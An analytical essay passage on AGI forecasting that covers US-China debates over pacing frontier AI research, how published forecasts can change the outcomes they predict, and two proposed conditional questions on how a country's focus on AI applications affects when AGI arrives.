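Forecasters could learn about application focus from work on pacing. If someone estimated how much a cap on research compute would delay AGI, with the spare chips going to customers, the estimate would also apply to a country that made the same change because it preferred applications. So far, discussion of pacing has concentrated on whether the United States would keep its lead.

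### Qian's reply

In December 2026 Qian replied that how much the United States feels able to slow down depends on both the size of its lead and the lead Americans would consider safe, which in turn depends on how threatening China seems. In the earlier example, companies seven months ahead can slow by seven months if they will accept a tie, by one month if they insist on staying six months ahead, and not at all if they want to be a year ahead.

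Qian argues that supposed Chinese advantages make Americans want a larger lead. China's talent, electricity and data make people think it is about to catch up. Its strength in selling AI, in open-weight models and in everyday adoption leads people to reason that the frontier is the one thing the United States is better at, so it must not give up any of that lead. In her view, this treats Chinese ambitions as achievements, resources as abilities, and a few striking examples as typical of the whole country.

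*America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War*, an opinion article published in The Cipher Brief in April 2026, concludes that China is probably ahead in spreading AI through the economy. It cites China's 54% share of new industrial robots, its rapid growth in electricity supply and 700 million downloads of Alibaba's Qwen models, but none of these figures measures how well Chinese companies use AI. The article uses the figures to argue against an all-out race, so believing that China is strong in AI applications doesn't always make people want to go faster.

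The economist Diana Choyleva disputes the separation between the frontier and adoption, arguing in *China is betting on spreading AI faster than the US can contain* that the two reinforce each other. DeepSeek's V4-Flash cost about three cents per test on one set of benchmarks, compared with $3.16 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and a model that cheap can go into machines and business processes where an expensive one would never be worth the price. Her evidence shows how better models help adoption, but not that adoption improves frontier models. Another of her examples, a robot that vaccinates pigs with 93% success, is useful to farmers but does little to bring AGI closer.

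Qian is persuasive about the frontier, but an official might want a lead of several months out of caution rather than anxiety. Outsiders can't measure the American lead exactly because companies keep their best models private, and a theft could remove much of it overnight. Parrack, who supports pacing, calls the lead functionally illusory while China can copy or steal the results.

Someone who cares mainly about national power might also have good reason to count Chinese adoption, as Ding's theory of diffusion implies. But they would still need to explain why slower frontier research would make the United States worse at adoption. Under a cap like Parrack's, American companies would have more chips for customers than before.

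### How a forecast can change the bet it describes

One limit of forecasting, according to Sarma and colleagues, is that forecasts affect what they predict. A government can respond to an early forecast for AGI by spending more, which might bring the date forward, or by slowing development down, which would push it back.

The AI Futures Project is trying to slow AI development. Its members published proposals for pacing American AI in August 2026, and Daniel Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September. In November the group presented its forecast of AGI in 2027 as a reason for an urgent pause. If Congress agreed to one, nobody could check whether AGI would have arrived in 2027 without it.

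Suppose that AGI has a 40% chance of arriving by 2030 without a slowdown and a 10% chance with one, and that nobody expects a slowdown. If publishing the 40% figure creates a 25% chance of a slowdown, the overall probability falls to 32.5%. The 40% figure remains accurate as a forecast conditional on no slowdown, but a reader who took it as the overall probability would now be wrong, because other readers' responses to it made a slowdown more likely.

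Fear of a rival has probably done more to speed AI up. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces American worries to a 2017 Chinese plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. Technology companies soon used the threat of China to argue against regulation and for military contracts. The Defense Department's request for AI funding rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. The companies' warnings may have contributed, but AI also improved greatly in those years, so the increase alone doesn't show how large their effect was.

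A Chinese target date thus helped to change American policy, although a target is neither a prediction nor an achievement. In RAND's *Infinite Potential*, players in an exercise faced the same difficulty when they had to respond to a fictional Chinese "moonshot" programme. They found that its timetable contained implicit claims about what Chinese AI could already do, and they had to judge whether those claims were true before deciding how seriously to take the dates.

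American forecasts might also change China's choice of applications. The writer Dean Ball said in December 2025 that he was relieved China's leaders didn't seem "AGI-pilled", meaning convinced that AGI is near and decisive. He feared that if they became convinced late, they would have to take greater risks to catch up. Chinese officials who believed a forecast that AGI would arrive in 2027 might move chips and money from factories to frontier models, changing a national choice that other forecasters had treated as fixed.

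News reports can make a date sound firmer than its source does. Anthropic wrote its paper on 2028 to argue for chip controls and against distillation, with its expectation of transformative AI by that year as background. The Financial Express article *Anthropic says AGI could arrive by 2028* presented the date as a finding of the company's research. An official who read only the headline might count the date as another independent forecast.

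### Two questions about applications

A forecasting question about applications has to hold chips and pace constant across cases, because otherwise the answer would mix their effects with those of the applications. It also needs an outcome that doesn't favour one application from the start, as a coding test would favour a country that had chosen coding.

The two questions below share the same outcome: by the end of 2032, an independent evaluator reports that one AI system completes month-long projects with 80% success in at least 15 of 20 office occupations. The evaluator names the occupations in advance, includes software development only once, and uses unpublished projects.

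- **American companies.** Suppose that the combined compute of the five largest American AI developers triples every year from 2027 to 2029, and that no government limits AI training. How likely is the outcome if audited accounts show that the companies used at least 70% of this compute for AI research and coding agents? How likely is it if they used at most 40%?
- **The Chinese government.** Suppose that Chinese developers have between 5% and 15% as much compute as American ones from 2027 to 2029, and that no government limits AI training. How likely is the outcome if more than half of the Chinese state's published AI spending goes to frontier models? How likely is it if more than half goes to robots and factory systems?

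In each case, the difference between a forecaster's two answers is an estimate of how much application focus matters. The difference would probably be larger for the question about the United States, because the leading country's choices have more effect on when AGI first arrives.

Nobody could answer either question well in 2026, because most of the necessary accounts don't exist. Anthropic's prospectus combines training, research and the company's own use of Claude in one figure, and the Chinese government has published no budget for AI Plus. Without those figures, a forecaster doesn't know where the two countries are starting from, and a judge couldn't tell which condition had been met.

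A question that holds compute constant also excludes the revenue from applications, which can bring AGI forward by paying for chips. If the question let compute vary, it would include that revenue, but also export controls, interest rates and everything else that determines how many chips a company can buy.

Like other conditional forecasts, these wouldn't show whether the choice of applications changes when AGI arrives, since American companies are most likely to put 70% of their compute into research and coding if coding agents are already improving fast. A government that subsidises computing time, as India's does, could test the effect more directly by using a lottery to divide that time between laboratories working on research agents and laboratories working on robots, then comparing their progress. But the results would be better evidence about small laboratories than about OpenAI or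 Anthropic.

Even with a perfect question, forecasters might not be precise enough to estimate the effect of a national choice. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel spreads the middle half of its probability for AGI over 26 years, or about two percentage points a year. If a change in a country's AI applications delayed AGI by three and a half months, the panel's probability of AGI by a given date would fall by about 0.6 points, far less than anyone can reliably judge. For a forecaster who spreads the same probability over three years, the drop would be nearly five points, which is at least large enough to notice.

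Only one of the two conditions in each question can come true, so nobody can score the forecast for the other. AGI will also first arrive only once, so forecasters cannot build a track record by predicting its arrival. They could build one on smaller questions, such as whether a company that moves a tenth of its chips from research to serving customers releases its next model late. Sarma and colleagues suggest forecasting tournaments on intermediate milestones, and these could include such questions if companies disclosed how they divide their chips.
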